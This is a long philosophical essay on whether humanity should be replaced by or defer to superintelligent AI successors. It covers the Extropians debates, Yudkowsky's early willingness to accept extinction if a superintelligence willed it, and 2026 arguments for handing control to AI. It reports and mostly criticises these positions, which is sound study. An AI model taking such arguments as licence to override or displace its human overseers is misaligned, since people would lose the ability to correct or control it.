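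Bostrom tells a story about a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea stretching to the horizon, and tells the villagers that so vast a country probably contains enormous riches. Bostrom thinks the space of posthuman lives is likewise so much larger than that of human lives that it probably contains some very great values.

The space of possible posthuman lives is larger than the space of human lives, so it probably contains both better and worse lives than ours. Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched, and claims only that some would be very good, so that people could aim for those. But a successor civilisation would occupy one particular part of the space. We can infer little from the size of the whole space about how good that part would be, unless the people who build the successor know how to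 choose a good one.

All this assumes Lewis's theory, which not everyone accepts. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, quotes Lewis's claim that people investigating values ignore the possibility that values might differ from what they are disposed to value. He thought they do so because no such possibility exists, and he asked anyone who disagreed for a detailed story of how it could happen. Svavarsdóttir answers that religion can supply such a story. A believer might hold, for instance, that God's purposes include goods that humans would never want, however well they understood them. If the believer is right, the minds' activity could be good even if Ana would reject it under ideal conditions.

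Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis hasn't shown what people ordinarily mean by "value", though his theory might still work as a proposal to reform the concept. This does little to weaken Bostrom's point, because he uses Lewis's theory mainly to illustrate that values can depend on human dispositions and still extend beyond what humans can appreciate.

### Whose disposition?

To know the minds' activity perfectly, Ana might need a much larger brain and several new senses. She might then no longer be human, or no longer be Ana. A steel spoon isn't fragile just because it would shatter if someone turned it into glass and dropped it. Similarly, if Ana would want the activity only after becoming a different kind of being, the disposition to want it seems to belong to that being and not to her.

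Bostrom's best answer compares becoming posthuman to growing up. Young children can't understand romantic love or why adults make such a fuss about it, and adults may be equally unable to understand posthuman emotions. He also lists conditions that would help a person remain herself through a great change: her new abilities add to her old ones, she changes gradually and chooses each step freely, and she keeps her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her friends. If Ana could get to know the activity under these conditions, there would be fairly good reason to call her verdict her own.

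The comparison with childhood is limited, though, because ordinary growth and education do not turn a human into a digital mind. Most children who are given enough food and affection come to understand love without anybody redesigning them, so it makes sense to say that the disposition was in them all along.

Humans may also have no gradual route to the activity. Bostrom himself says that some ways of living may be possible but not possible *for us*, and compares this to an old worry about heaven. In Christian theology, souls lose many of their bodily attributes before entering heaven, and sceptics doubt that the soul that arrives is still the same person.

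The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a related problem in a paper that Norlin (1995) reviews. She criticized a family of theories on which a person's good is whatever her "Ideal Advisor", a fully informed version of herself, would want her to pursue. Rosati argued that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. If Ana's advisor had vividly experienced ten thousand different lives, she might care about very little that matters to Ana, so her advice could be useless to Ana even if it were excellent for someone like the advisor.

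### Learning or tampering

Someone who takes heroin for a month will be much better acquainted with it than before, and will probably want it more. Few people would conclude that she had valued heroin all along. Lewis's theory can explain why, because many addicts wish they didn't want the drug. But another drug could remove that wish too, leaving the addict glad to crave it.

The theory also requires clear thinking, which might rule out the second drug. But the drug might leave her reasoning intact and change only what she cares about. To rule it out, one has to distinguish learning what something is like from having one's tastes altered to suit it.

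Vaccari repeats another of Agar's examples, in which posthumans with a highly developed sense of smell take a refined pleasure in the scent of dog excrement. He sees no reason why parents today should count this among their own values and enhance their children to share it. The example combines two separate changes. A better nose would let the children detect more in the smell, but they would also need different tastes to enjoy it. Perfumers, for instance, have very good noses and still avoid dog excrement. So one could let acquaintance improve Ana's perception without changing her tastes, and then see what she wanted.

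In some cases the two changes may be impossible to separate. A man who could explain exactly how every joke works but had never found one funny would not fully know what humour is. If the minds' activity is like humour, Ana can't fully know it without coming to like it, and her liking it would be poor evidence that it was a value for her beforehand.

### When reflection doesn't bring agreement

Even if each person's ideal verdict is well defined, different people's verdicts may differ. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this failure to converge a recurring problem for dispositional theories. Lewis listed "Who are 'we'?" among the questions his definition raises. Bostrom avoids the problem in his summary by referring to what is a value for *you*, but he faces it again when he writes about human values in general.

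Vaccari objects that Bostrom's "we" covers only a small part of humanity. In one passage, Bostrom describes "us" as people who live in cities, buy food from the supermarket, drive cars and know how old the universe is. Rich city-dwellers might share their deepest values with everyone else, but Bostrom would have to show that they do.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar test for humanity as a whole, called coherent extrapolated volition. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) describes it as what humanity would collectively want if it were more rational, knowledgeable and united. But whether humanity would unite is much of what is in doubt. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) discusses a story in which religious fundamentalists and an atheist accept each other's rational arguments and find that they share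 a single extrapolated volition. The paper doesn't find this idea very useful, and suggests that the arguments a community accepts depend on its own norms for what counts as a good argument. If that is right, two communities could reason further and still disagree as much as before.

One person can also reach different verdicts depending on how she is idealised. *On the limits of idealized values* lists ways of idealising someone, such as giving her all the relevant information, letting her imagine the facts vividly, removing her biases, or having representatives of different perspectives argue and vote. Ana might love the activity after experiencing it vividly but vote against it after a long debate. Lewis's theory gives a single answer only if one of these procedures is the right one.

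People would presumably still agree about some things, such as that agony is bad. But the digital minds' activity might be valuable by Ana's values and not by her brother's, in which case it has no single worth by human values.

### Being Haydn

Even if Ana would, after ideal reflection, want to take part in the activity, her wish isn't satisfied in the test case, where she has been dead for centuries and the minds are doing it without her. Similarly, a hungry woman's wish to eat isn't satisfied when strangers have dinner, although she may be glad for them.

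If she would want the activity to exist, whoever does it, then the minds' civilisation gives her what she would want. Many people want there to be great music after their deaths and don't insist on hearing it. So before applying Lewis's test, one has to specify whether the thing in question is doing the activity oneself or the activity being done by anyone.

Bostrom makes a similar distinction with an imaginary man called Joe Bloggs, who thinks that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. It doesn't follow that turning into Haydn would be good for Bloggs. He would lose his memories, goals and personality, and so might cease to exist. He might also have to break commitments that matter to him, such as those to Mrs Bloggs.

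Bloggs can still be glad that there was a Haydn. A successionist needs a similar attitude on a larger scale, because the humans who make way for a successor don't become it. Bostrom's claim that transhumanism helps people realise their own ideals is about people who become posthuman themselves. It doesn't support replacing them unless their ideals include the existence of such a successor.

### Judges who know both lives

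John Stuart Mill proposed a different way to compare lives in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He held that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer, apart from any feeling that they ought to prefer it. He wrote that it is better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig, and that if the pig disagrees, it is because the pig knows only its own side of the question.

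Bostrom uses the same kind of reasoning to defend longer lives. He thinks 90-year-olds are better judges of whether life past 90 is worth living than the many young people who say they wouldn't want it. He cites a study in which 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 said how much of their remaining time they would trade for excellent health. About 41% would give up none of it, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. The people who answered on the patients' behalf expected them to trade much more.

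He also points out that many able-bodied people say they would rather die than be paralysed from the waist down, yet most people who become paralysed this way find their lives worth living. They have known both conditions, so by Mill's test their opinion should count for more. Outsiders are wrong largely because they don't foresee how well patients adapt. This is good evidence that people can badly underrate a life unlike their own. A human who thinks the digital minds' lives must be empty could be making the same mistake.

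But a paralysed woman is still the same person, with much the same tastes and friends, whereas Mill's test is difficult to apply across species because a judge has lived as only one of them. Mill, for example, had never lived as a pig. The minds in the test case descend from a single AI and have never been human, and we have never been minds like theirs, so neither they nor we can compare the two kinds of life from experience.

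Superintelligent minds might have read everything humans ever wrote. Whether that would teach them what it is like to be human depends on a dispute about experience. gwern's *Against Utilitarianism*, in a summary of the philosopher David Sobel's work, sets out the claim that experiences may contain information one can't obtain in any other way. A commenter wondered whether this repeats a mistake about Mary, the colour scientist in a well-known thought experiment. Mary has learned every physical fact about colour in a black-and-white room, and many philosophers think she still learns something new when she first sees red. If they are right, superintelligent minds could study humans forever without knowing what it is like to be one.

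A person who had uploaded herself and then joined in the activity would seem to be a better judge because she would have lived both lives, though she would have lost one part of ordinary human life, which is not knowing what the activity is like. She could remember that ignorance, but she could return to it only by erasing her memories of the activity, and then she would no longer know both lives.

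Her preference would also be open to dispute. Mill knew that some people who have enjoyed higher pleasures later turn to lower ones, and he explained that they had lost the capacity for the higher kind. Either side could use this kind of explanation to dismiss her preference. If the uploaded woman preferred the minds' way of life, a defender of humanity could say that she had lost her feeling for human life. If she chose human life instead, a successionist could say that she had never really mastered the activity.

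Bostrom suspects that gifted people are at least as keen as others to improve their gifts. This would be some evidence that even greater abilities are worth having, since people with a high level of an ability are probably good judges of what a little more would add. He admits in a footnote that these people may have become gifted because they were unusually keen to begin with. Even if he is right, a violinist's wish to play better is little evidence about the value of an activity that no human has begun to learn.

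### Becoming a vampire

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say that it is wonderful, but that you can't understand what it is like while you are human. Paul calls an experience *epistemically* transformative if you can't know what it is like until you have it, and *personally* transformative if it changes what you care about. Becoming a vampire would be both, and Paul thinks having a first child may be too.

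Such choices are a problem for the standard theory of rational decision, in which you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. You don't know how good being a vampire would be for you, so one of the numbers is missing. Even if you learned it, it may change once you have been bitten. Suppose you rate your human life at 50. You rate a vampire's life at 20 by your present tastes, but you would rate it at 95 as a vampire. You should refuse if you use the 20 and accept if you use the 95, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them.

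Paul suggests that you can still choose rationally by asking instead whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. Someone might have a child because they want to find out, without pretending to know how it will turn out.

The digital minds' reports of excellent lives resemble the vampires' recommendation. But Paul's solution doesn't apply to replacement, because the humans who chose it would be gone before they could discover anything, and the digital minds would have no earlier life to compare with their own. It is a much better fit for a person who uploads herself, since she would at least be there to find out.

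### An unknown as a reason

Vaccari's main objection to Bostrom is that something unknown can't be a reason for anything. People who have never tried kite-surfing can sensibly agree to it because they have reasons they understand, such as that it is safe and they like flying. He thinks nobody can give such reasons for posthuman goods that lie beyond human comprehension. The advice to explore new realms of value would not help parents choose a child's traits, because if more kinds of experience are always better, gills would seem as worthwhile as wings.

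Vaccari also doubts that anyone could work out whether a posthuman world would be better than ours. Such a world would result from countless separate choices by people with different values, and greater abilities don't reliably make lives go better. Someone whose parents made him a mathematical genius might prefer to drink beer and watch soap operas. In an example he takes from the bioethicist Allen Buchanan and his colleagues, a woman with exceptional empathy uses it to sell non-existent properties to vulnerable pensioners.

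Vaccari applies the same reasoning to people who oppose enhancement because they expect a dreadful posthuman future. If nobody can predict what posthuman life would be like, their fears are no more justified than Bostrom's hopes.

His objection works well against anyone who claims to know that posthuman life would be better, but it is too strong as a general rule about reasons. Governments pay for basic research without knowing what scientists will find, which is sensible because earlier research often turned up something useful. Bostrom could likewise say that people have often discovered new things to value, such as chess and chamber music, and so have some reason to keep looking.

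That is a reason to explore, and Bostrom recommends exploring carefully and in small steps. He thinks people may not know which parts of themselves they are willing to give up until they better understand the alternatives. They can learn this only if they survive each step and can decline the next. Replacing humanity with a successor would leave no humans to learn from the result.

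## The successor's own point of view

If a successor left no humans alive, only the successor could judge how things had turned out. Some people aren't troubled by this, because they think the successor is the right judge anyway. They may think a superintelligence would judge value better than we do, so we should leave the question to it. Or they may think a successor's value depends only on its own point of view, so nobody else's opinion of it counts.

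People who ask "who are we to judge?" may have either reason in mind, but the two can't both be right. The first requires that humans and the superintelligence are trying to answer the same question, and the second requires that there is no shared question. Deference, which means accepting someone else's judgement in place of your own, is reasonable only when the question is shared. If you can't read a distant road sign, it makes sense to rely on a friend with better eyes, because you are both looking at the same sign, but it makes no sense to rely on that friend to find out what your favourite colour is.

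### The Extropians debate

Members of the Extropians list argued about deference in December 1998, under the subject line *Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?* They used "singularity" to mean the moment when superintelligence replaces humans as the main source of change. Yudkowsky, who later became known for warning about AI, was nineteen and looking forward to it.

Yudkowsky didn't trust human goals and wanted a goal that came from pure logic instead. *Singularity of another kind* (Hughes, 1998) quotes his explanation that people got their emotions in the days of hunter-gatherer tribes and now spend most of the day fighting other people's emotions or their own. In his view, someone who puts survival first may feel cagey and selfish but is "just embracing a set of genetic puppet strings".

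Yudkowsky's argument assumed that nobody knew what the objective morality was. Bostrom called this premise false, and Yudkowsky (1998) replied that perhaps he should have distinguished absolute from probabilistic knowledge. The distinction matters because someone who thinks killing everybody is very probably wrong has a reason to doubt a superintelligence that concludes otherwise.

Paul Hughes (not the James Hughes who later answered Agar) objected that he was more certain of his own awareness than of anything about a singularity. Yudkowsky answered that certainty has nothing to do with moral value. He was more certain that the Second World War had happened than that superintelligence was possible, he said, but everyone knew that superintelligence was preferable. Yudkowsky gave a 98% probability that the singularity was a good thing, and only a 40% probability that human awareness was.

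Yudkowsky pointed out that he had never proposed to exterminate humanity himself. But he accepted that "extermination may be the ethically correct thing to do", and he would go along with a superintelligence's opinion even if he knew we would die as a result. He thought only a superintelligence should decide whether an end justified such means, given how badly humans had done with that kind of reasoning. Humans have done badly with it, but many who took part in massacres were deferring to someone they thought wiser.

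Hughes replied with the example of the Borg, half-machine beings in *Star Trek* who have far better technology than humans, absorb other species into a single collective, and call their goal "Perfection". He asked whether Yudkowsky would let the Borg assimilate him if they arrived that day. Hughes said he would resist and hope to become something more like an Organian, one of the show's gentler superior beings.

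Yudkowsky could have answered that he meant to defer to a mind that knew what was right, not to just any mind with better machines. But he would then need a way to tell the two apart, since the Borg and a morally perfect superintelligence would both be far more capable than we are and might both be completely sure of themselves.

In a post the following month, Yudkowsky (1999) described objective morality as an unknown physical object that roughly corresponds to human goals and "motivates superintelligences". He wrote that, for all anyone knew, the ultimate meaning of life could be "some kind of exotic knot of energy". If he had to choose between humans and superintelligences, he would side with the superintelligences, though he didn't expect them to treat him any better for it.

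The same post contains a puzzle. If the logical thing for superintelligences to do is to wipe out the mortals who built them, then mortals who can follow this logic will refuse to build any. Yudkowsky seems to have been an exception, because he had already announced that he would accept the result. Most people would stop if they learned that their invention would conclude that everyone should die, but a builder who has decided to defer to it no longer has that reason.

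### Goals and observers

In March 2000 Yudkowsky argued with another member, who signed as den Otter, about whether to build an AI first or to upload people and make them superintelligent. Yudkowsky favoured an AI he called a Sysop, which would run in the background like an operating system and give everybody as much freedom as possible. One of den Otter's posts quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky imagined that the two of them were superintelligent Minds and that an "Objective third Mind" decided they needed killing. He thought they would both agree and commit suicide.

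Den Otter thought this was backwards, and that goals depend on the observer by default. Yudkowsky replied that he should have said observer-*biased* goals were products of evolution. He argued that even if every goal must be somebody's, one could still build a Sysop whose goals didn't favour any observer.

The correction separates whoever values something from whoever benefits, as with the woman who left money to protect whales. Even if den Otter is right that there are no goals without someone to hold them, it doesn't follow that every mind must be selfish.

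Den Otter (2000) called the new wording "a lot better" but still regarded a totally selfless being as a lower form of life, though he admitted this might be a matter of taste. He thought altruism was a survival strategy for weak creatures who need one another, and that a superintelligence strong enough to eliminate its rivals would have no use for it. Yudkowsky believed that true knowledge of the ultimate laws of physics would settle whether an objective morality existed, but den Otter thought the answer would always be an educated guess.

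Den Otter's practical advice fits his view that value depends on the observer. He thought it better to be that observer, and planned to "upload, expand, reconsider". He would rather have faced a thousand equals than one vastly superior mind, because he could at least bargain with equals.

Den Otter didn't treat all goals as equally arbitrary, though. He put suffering at −1, the absence of emotion at 0 and pleasure at 1, called pleasure good by definition, and thought a superintelligence looking for the ultimate good might well rediscover this. If every superintelligence would find that pleasure is good, there is at least one shared truth about value, which conflicts with his argument against such truths.

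### Sorting pebbles

Yudkowsky's position had also begun to shift. In the same exchange he put the chance of success between 10% and 70%. He counted an AI with "External goals" hostile to humans as one kind of failure, though in 1998 he had been ready to accept such goals as correct. But he hadn't given up on an objective morality, since he also wrote in 2000 that he would forget about the singularity if serving the ultimate good required it.

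Goertzel (2004) reports in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* that Yudkowsky's priority by then was what he called humaneness, which includes compassion, curiosity, a sense of humour and the wish to be a better person. Yudkowsky now wanted people to build an AI with this kind of altruism from the start, whereas he had earlier wanted them to build a mind and accept whatever it decided.

His parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) illustrates why. It describes a species that cares above all about sorting pebbles into correct heaps, though its members can't explain what makes a heap correct. Heaps of 23 and 29 are correct. An ancient leader once declared a heap of 91 correct, but some centuries later the wisest pebble-sorters came to feel he had been wrong. Two countries fought a war over heaps of 1,957 until a philosopher displayed a heap of 19 beside a heap of 103.

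The reader can work out that the correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles. Heaps of 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (19 × 103) are therefore incorrect. Some pebble-sorters expect any sufficiently intelligent AI to build only correct heaps, because even a fairly stupid pebble-sorter can see that a heap of 8 is wrong.

A superintelligence would recognise prime numbers much better than the pebble-sorters do. It could settle all their disputes and still have no interest in making heaps. So a mind can fully understand a standard without caring about it. The digital minds might likewise understand exactly what we mean by kindness and have no wish to be kind.

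The parable shows only that we can't assume our moral reasons apply to every rational mind because they seem obvious to us. It doesn't show that human morality is like pebble-sorting. Someone who believes in moral truth can still say that another creature's agony gives every rational mind a reason to help, whereas a heap of 91 pebbles gives nobody a reason to do anything. Nor does the parable make value relative. Whether 1,957 is prime doesn't depend on who is asking, and a human and a pebble-sorter, like Fred and the monster, can agree on every answer and still want different things.

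Bostrom had made a similar distinction on the mailing list. Yudkowsky accused him of inconsistency for holding both that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognise good and bad and that its builders should give it particular values. Bostrom (1998) replied that a superintelligence could work out what people mean by words such as "good" and "right", including how they intend them to apply to particular cases. On this view, people could ask a superintelligence what human values imply without assuming that it shared them, as a pebble-sorter might ask it about a heap of 4,001 pebbles.

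### Choosing where to start

Someone has to decide which values to give an AI, or at least which kind of AI to build. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel concluded that the first choice of values must be nonrational, because reason draws conclusions from premises, and ethics at its most abstract level is about which premises to begin with.

His own proposal, the Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth, is to maximise happiness, growth and choice together. He started with happiness, but maximising it alone might turn the universe into one endless wave of ecstasy with no thought or life in it. So he added growth, by which he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He then added choice, because he admitted that maximising only happiness and growth would probably not preserve humans, who are far from maximally happy.

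Respect for choice is the part of Goertzel's ethics that protects humans, but it protects them least when they need it most, in a conflict with the digital minds. Suppose the minds want to use the Earth's matter for their activity, and humans want to go on living there. Goertzel's rule is to favor the side whose choice will lead to more happiness and growth in the universe, which would probably be the minds. His variant that puts choice first has the same rule for conflicts.

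Goertzel also tried to explain why some principles seem more convincing than others. He suspected that happiness, growth, choice and a moderate level of compassion are attractors for minds and societies in general, meaning patterns they tend to fall into from many different starting points. If so, a superintelligence might arrive at them by itself. But a pattern can recur in very different systems without being good, as parasites and arms races do.

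Goertzel didn't want to defer to humanity either. Most people believe in God and consider this a good part of being human, so an AI built to reflect what humans wish they were would presumably share the belief. He thought the belief did more harm than good and didn't want to pass it on. He knew it might seem "bizarrely egomaniacal" to overrule most of the species, but pointed out that most people had once accepted slavery.

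Anyone who wants to defer to a superintelligence has to choose which one, because many are possible and they would reach different verdicts. That choice requires a judgement about value, which humans have to make.

### Three premises

The case for deference rests on three premises:

1. There is a moral truth that holds for humans and superintelligences alike.
2. A superintelligence would find it.
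3. Having found it, the superintelligence would act on it.

All three have to be true. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all three together about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) recommends giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think hard about ethics and sometimes change their values as a result. It is the fullest recent defence of deference, written by a pseudonymous philosophy blogger as a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought.

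The first premise depends on the old question of whether anything is good from no one's point of view. A truth about what everyone has reason to do would also be enough for the argument. If the premise is false, Bentham's Bulldog's fallback is that the AIs would look for a compromise among the moral theories that humans would hold after ideal reflection. Suppose half of humanity would end up wanting the greatest total well-being, 30% would hold a person-affecting view, and 20% would count only lives above a certain quality. The AIs would then decide as if those theories had seats in a parliament in the same proportions.

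This is a different kind of deference, closer to what Bostrom described in 1998. The AI would be an expert on human values rather than on value itself. It would still need a way to choose among methods of idealising people, since different methods could produce different parliaments.

For the second premise, Bentham's Bulldog argues that every past society has committed grave moral errors, and that it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. This is a good reason to doubt ourselves, but it is a reason to trust an AI only if those societies erred because they lacked intelligence, and some of them had brilliant philosophers who owned slaves. If a mind has to feel pain to understand why pain is bad, a superintelligence that feels nothing would also be missing some of the evidence.

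Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, considers how a sentient superintelligence might judge us, assuming no link between intelligence, sentience and morality. He lists principles that such minds might hold and rates his confidence in each, making clear that the ratings are subjective. He has low confidence that beings with greater sentience will be morally better, but high confidence that they will put their own needs above those of humans. He also expects superintelligences to vary more than people do, with the worst more malicious than we can imagine and the best having higher moralities than we can conceive. If he is right about this variation, it matters a great deal which superintelligence one defers to.

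The pebble-sorters give a reason to doubt the third premise, and so does ordinary life, where people often keep doing things they have come to believe are wrong. Bentham's Bulldog uses this as a reason not to leave humans in charge, but it also shows that knowing what is right doesn't guarantee doing it. Bentham's Bulldog responds by making good motivation a condition of handing over control. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming and see them make smaller decisions well, such as the decisions involved in running a company. This clearly improves on Yudkowsky's 1998 position, but it requires humans to be able to recognise a morally serious AI before they defer to it.

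Humans would also have to recognise an AI that was good at moral philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying philosophers and designing philosophy tests, and then asking the AI whether there are any moral truths. But philosophers disagree, and human markers will favour answers they already find convincing. Ethics also has no equivalent of the simple programs that can check a long mathematical proof line by line, even if nobody understands the proof.

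This problem becomes acute if the AI's answer is shocking. Suppose you give a 1% chance to the claim that humanity ought to end. An AI that answers 95% of yes-or-no moral questions correctly, whichever way the true answer goes, tells you that the claim is true. Your new estimate should be

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 16%.

So the AI would still be much more likely to be wrong than right. If it were right 99.9% of the time, the estimated chance that it was right in this case would be about 91%. Whether to believe it therefore depends on its exact reliability, which people could measure only if they already had the answers to a great many moral questions.

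You might also believe the AI and not care. Philosophers distinguish caring about the good *de re*, which means caring about particular good things such as your children or a forest, from caring about it *de dicto*, which means caring about whatever turns out to be good. Bentham's Bulldog replies that a true moral claim is by definition about something you should care about, so you should change any preferences that conflict with it. That follows if moral truths are of this kind. But many people would think something was wrong with a father who learned that morality required the end of humanity and was willing to give up his children because of it.

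Bentham's Bulldog guesses that, if there is a moral truth, a future under human control would have less than 1% of the value of the best possible future. Deferring to the AI would then be the better bet even if it had only a 2% chance of reaching the best future and otherwise produced nothing of value. But failure could be much worse than that if the AI filled space with suffering. The 1% estimate also measures value by the true moral theory, whatever that is. A future in which humans stay in charge and live well might rate very highly by the values most people now hold.

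### Is it good because the AI wills it?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. In The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, the bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick likewise asks whether AI would choose things because they were good, or whether they would be good because AI chose them. He was responding to a founder of AGI House, a shared home for AI developers in Silicon Valley, who had compared the coming of AI to the Second Coming.

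If things are good because the AI chooses them, the AI can't make a moral mistake. If it chose to torture everyone, torture would be good. Calling the AI good would then mean only that it does what it chooses to do, which is also true of the Borg. And if two superintelligences chose opposite things, both choices would be good.

If the AI chooses things because they are good, then there is a standard independent of the AI, which it may or may not meet. Deferring to the AI can make sense in that case, as it can with a doctor. The patient's condition determines whether a diagnosis is correct, so a doctor can be an expert, but she can also be wrong, and her patients can ask for a second opinion.

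Religious believers often reject the choice because they think God and goodness are inseparable. Kaebnick thinks nobody can say this about AI. We can easily imagine an AI choosing something bad, and he wonders why anyone would assume it would choose good at all. One can add that engineers could have built a different AI with different aims, so goodness can hardly consist of the aims this one happens to have.

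Yudkowsky's 1999 definition of objective morality comes close to the first option, because it includes whatever motivates superintelligences. But it also requires objective morality to correspond roughly to human goals. If superintelligences wanted something that had nothing to do with human goals, it wouldn't count as objective morality. Humans would then have to check the correspondence themselves, though, and at the time Yudkowsky wanted to leave such decisions to the superintelligence.

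### Success by its own lights

The second argument for leaving judgement to the successor is that its way of life can be good or bad only by its own standard. If so, humans who call that way of life worthless are wrongly judging it by theirs. This argument doesn't require the successor to be wise.

The standard example of an AI with pointless aims is one whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it turned the whole galaxy into paperclips, it would have succeeded completely by its own standards, as would any other AI that achieved its goals.

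Suppose a builder can create either the paperclip AI or the digital minds of the test case. The paperclip AI would rate its own world 100 and the minds' world 0, and the minds would do the reverse. Before either exists, the builder has no successor's standard to use. Afterwards, whichever one the builder created will approve of the choice. So the claim that value exists only by a successor's own standard gives no reason to create one successor rather than another, or to create one at all.

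If the builder chose the successor that would find its aims easiest to satisfy, the best choice might be the mind that wants only fourteen stars to exist. Choosing this way also assumes that more satisfaction is better, which is a standard for comparing successors from outside, and the claim was supposed to rule out such standards.

If outsiders can't criticize any successor, they can't praise one either. This argument therefore gives little help to successionists, who think that a worthy successor would be better than an unworthy one, and often that it would be better than humanity.

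### Goals and feelings

Something can have value from its own point of view only if it has one. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, considers whether having a goal is enough. Engineers train some AIs with a reward function, which gives better results a higher score. If happiness means a high score, the paperclip AI is extremely happy, yet few people would think a universe of paperclips was wonderful. The post also describes an electrical switch with two positions, labelled "pleasure" and "pain", and hardly anybody would think it mattered how the switch was set.

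Adding more switches to the device or giving it a harder goal doesn't seem to help. A chess program has a point of view in a thin sense, because it ranks millions of positions by its own standard, but losing isn't bad for it in the way that losing can be bad for a child. The phrase "by its own lights" suggests a mind that enjoys its success, and having a goal isn't enough to give a program such a mind.

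The forum post concludes that experiences matter to the extent that they resemble human ones, and tentatively defines consciousness as similarity to one's own mind. This deals with the switch, but it also implies that a person from a distant culture is less conscious than one's neighbour, a bad consequence that the author sees and is very reluctant to accept.

A commenter thought that a species with no sense of humour would be mistaken to dismiss ours as worthless. The author answered that nobody could show that the species was objectively wrong. The commenter then asked whether the author would say the same of aliens who had never felt anything like torture and saw nothing bad about torturing humans.

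Felt experience is a better test of whether a successor matters than similarity to us, because a life can go well or badly for a mind whose feelings are nothing like ours. Some philosophers think that a being with complex aims and the ability to reflect on them would matter even without feelings. They would have to explain what such a being has that a large company lacks, since companies also pursue goals and revise them.

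Whether a successor has feelings doesn't fully determine its value either. In *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano separates two properties an AI might have. It might be a moral patient, meaning that it can suffer or be wronged, and it might have preferences we would be glad to see satisfied. A sadist is a moral patient, but nobody should want his preferences satisfied. An AI that felt nothing might still have preferences we would welcome, such as filling the galaxy with happy creatures and leaving them free.

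Christiano worried that compassionate people might start from the reasonable view that we should care about an AI's welfare if it can suffer, and wrongly conclude that we should be happy with whatever it chooses to do. He suspected that people are tempted to make this mistake because they compare AIs to children, and he thought it would be just as accurate to compare them to corporations. We can picture our mechanical children spreading through the universe and making some strange kind of art, but we can just as easily picture an automated PepsiCo doing so in pursuit of some strange kind of profit.

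Christiano still thought that an AI with different values from ours might flourish in a way that we could be happy about. He guessed that this possibility would recover about 25% of the expected value that people would lose by failing to give an AI the values they intended, but said that more thought might bring the figure down to zero or raise it above 90%. The range is wide because so little is known about the question. But these are human estimates made by human standards, so his hope for such an AI doesn't depend on the idea that only the AI can judge itself.

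### Handing over

In the 2026 dispute over handover, Scott Alexander favors almost complete deference. Once people were satisfied that a godlike AI was aligned, he would just tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. If no one could, Alexander's condition would never be met, and his proposal would not support handing over to an AI that merely seemed kind.

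The dispute reached the heads of the companies in November. The Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Amodei, the company's head, replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". Axios stood by its story.

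People disagree about how much weight to give Dario Amodei's denial that he supports AI handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

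Amodei's stated reason doesn't depend on AI having poor judgement. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, and argued that even if a central authority could decide things more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. Someone could therefore accept all three premises of the case for deference and still refuse to defer, because they think people should make their own decisions even when another mind would make better ones.

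Bentham's Bulldog doubts that self-determination is worth so much. Voters already hand power to representatives, and democracy may be valuable only because it tends to produce good decisions. But voters can dismiss their representatives at the next election, and they might be unable to dismiss an AI that controlled the legal system, as Bentham's Bulldog says AIs eventually would. The essay also suggests a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and the AIs decide what to do with the rest of space.

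The essay also argues that human values will change beyond recognition anyway, unless someone locks in the present ones, which would be as bad as if the ancient Egyptians had locked in theirs. If so, the change might as well come from careful moral reflection. This is a persuasive reason not to freeze today's values, but a less persuasive one for having AIs do the reflecting, since people could use them as advisers and reject advice they found unconvincing. Bentham's Bulldog expects that people would reject too much of it.

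Amodei also distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it do a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Patients who rely on an AI to find a drug defer to it about means, because they have already decided that they want to get well. People who let an AI decide what humanity should become defer to it about ends. The pebble-sorters could safely let a machine count their pebbles, but letting it decide what pebbles were for would be much riskier.

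The line may be hard to maintain. Mowshowitz thinks every plan he knows of for avoiding handover is at least as bad as handover, except not building superintelligence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People could then still hold elections and pass laws, but they would have to trust an AI's predictions of what the laws would do, and before long perhaps its judgment of which results were worth wanting.
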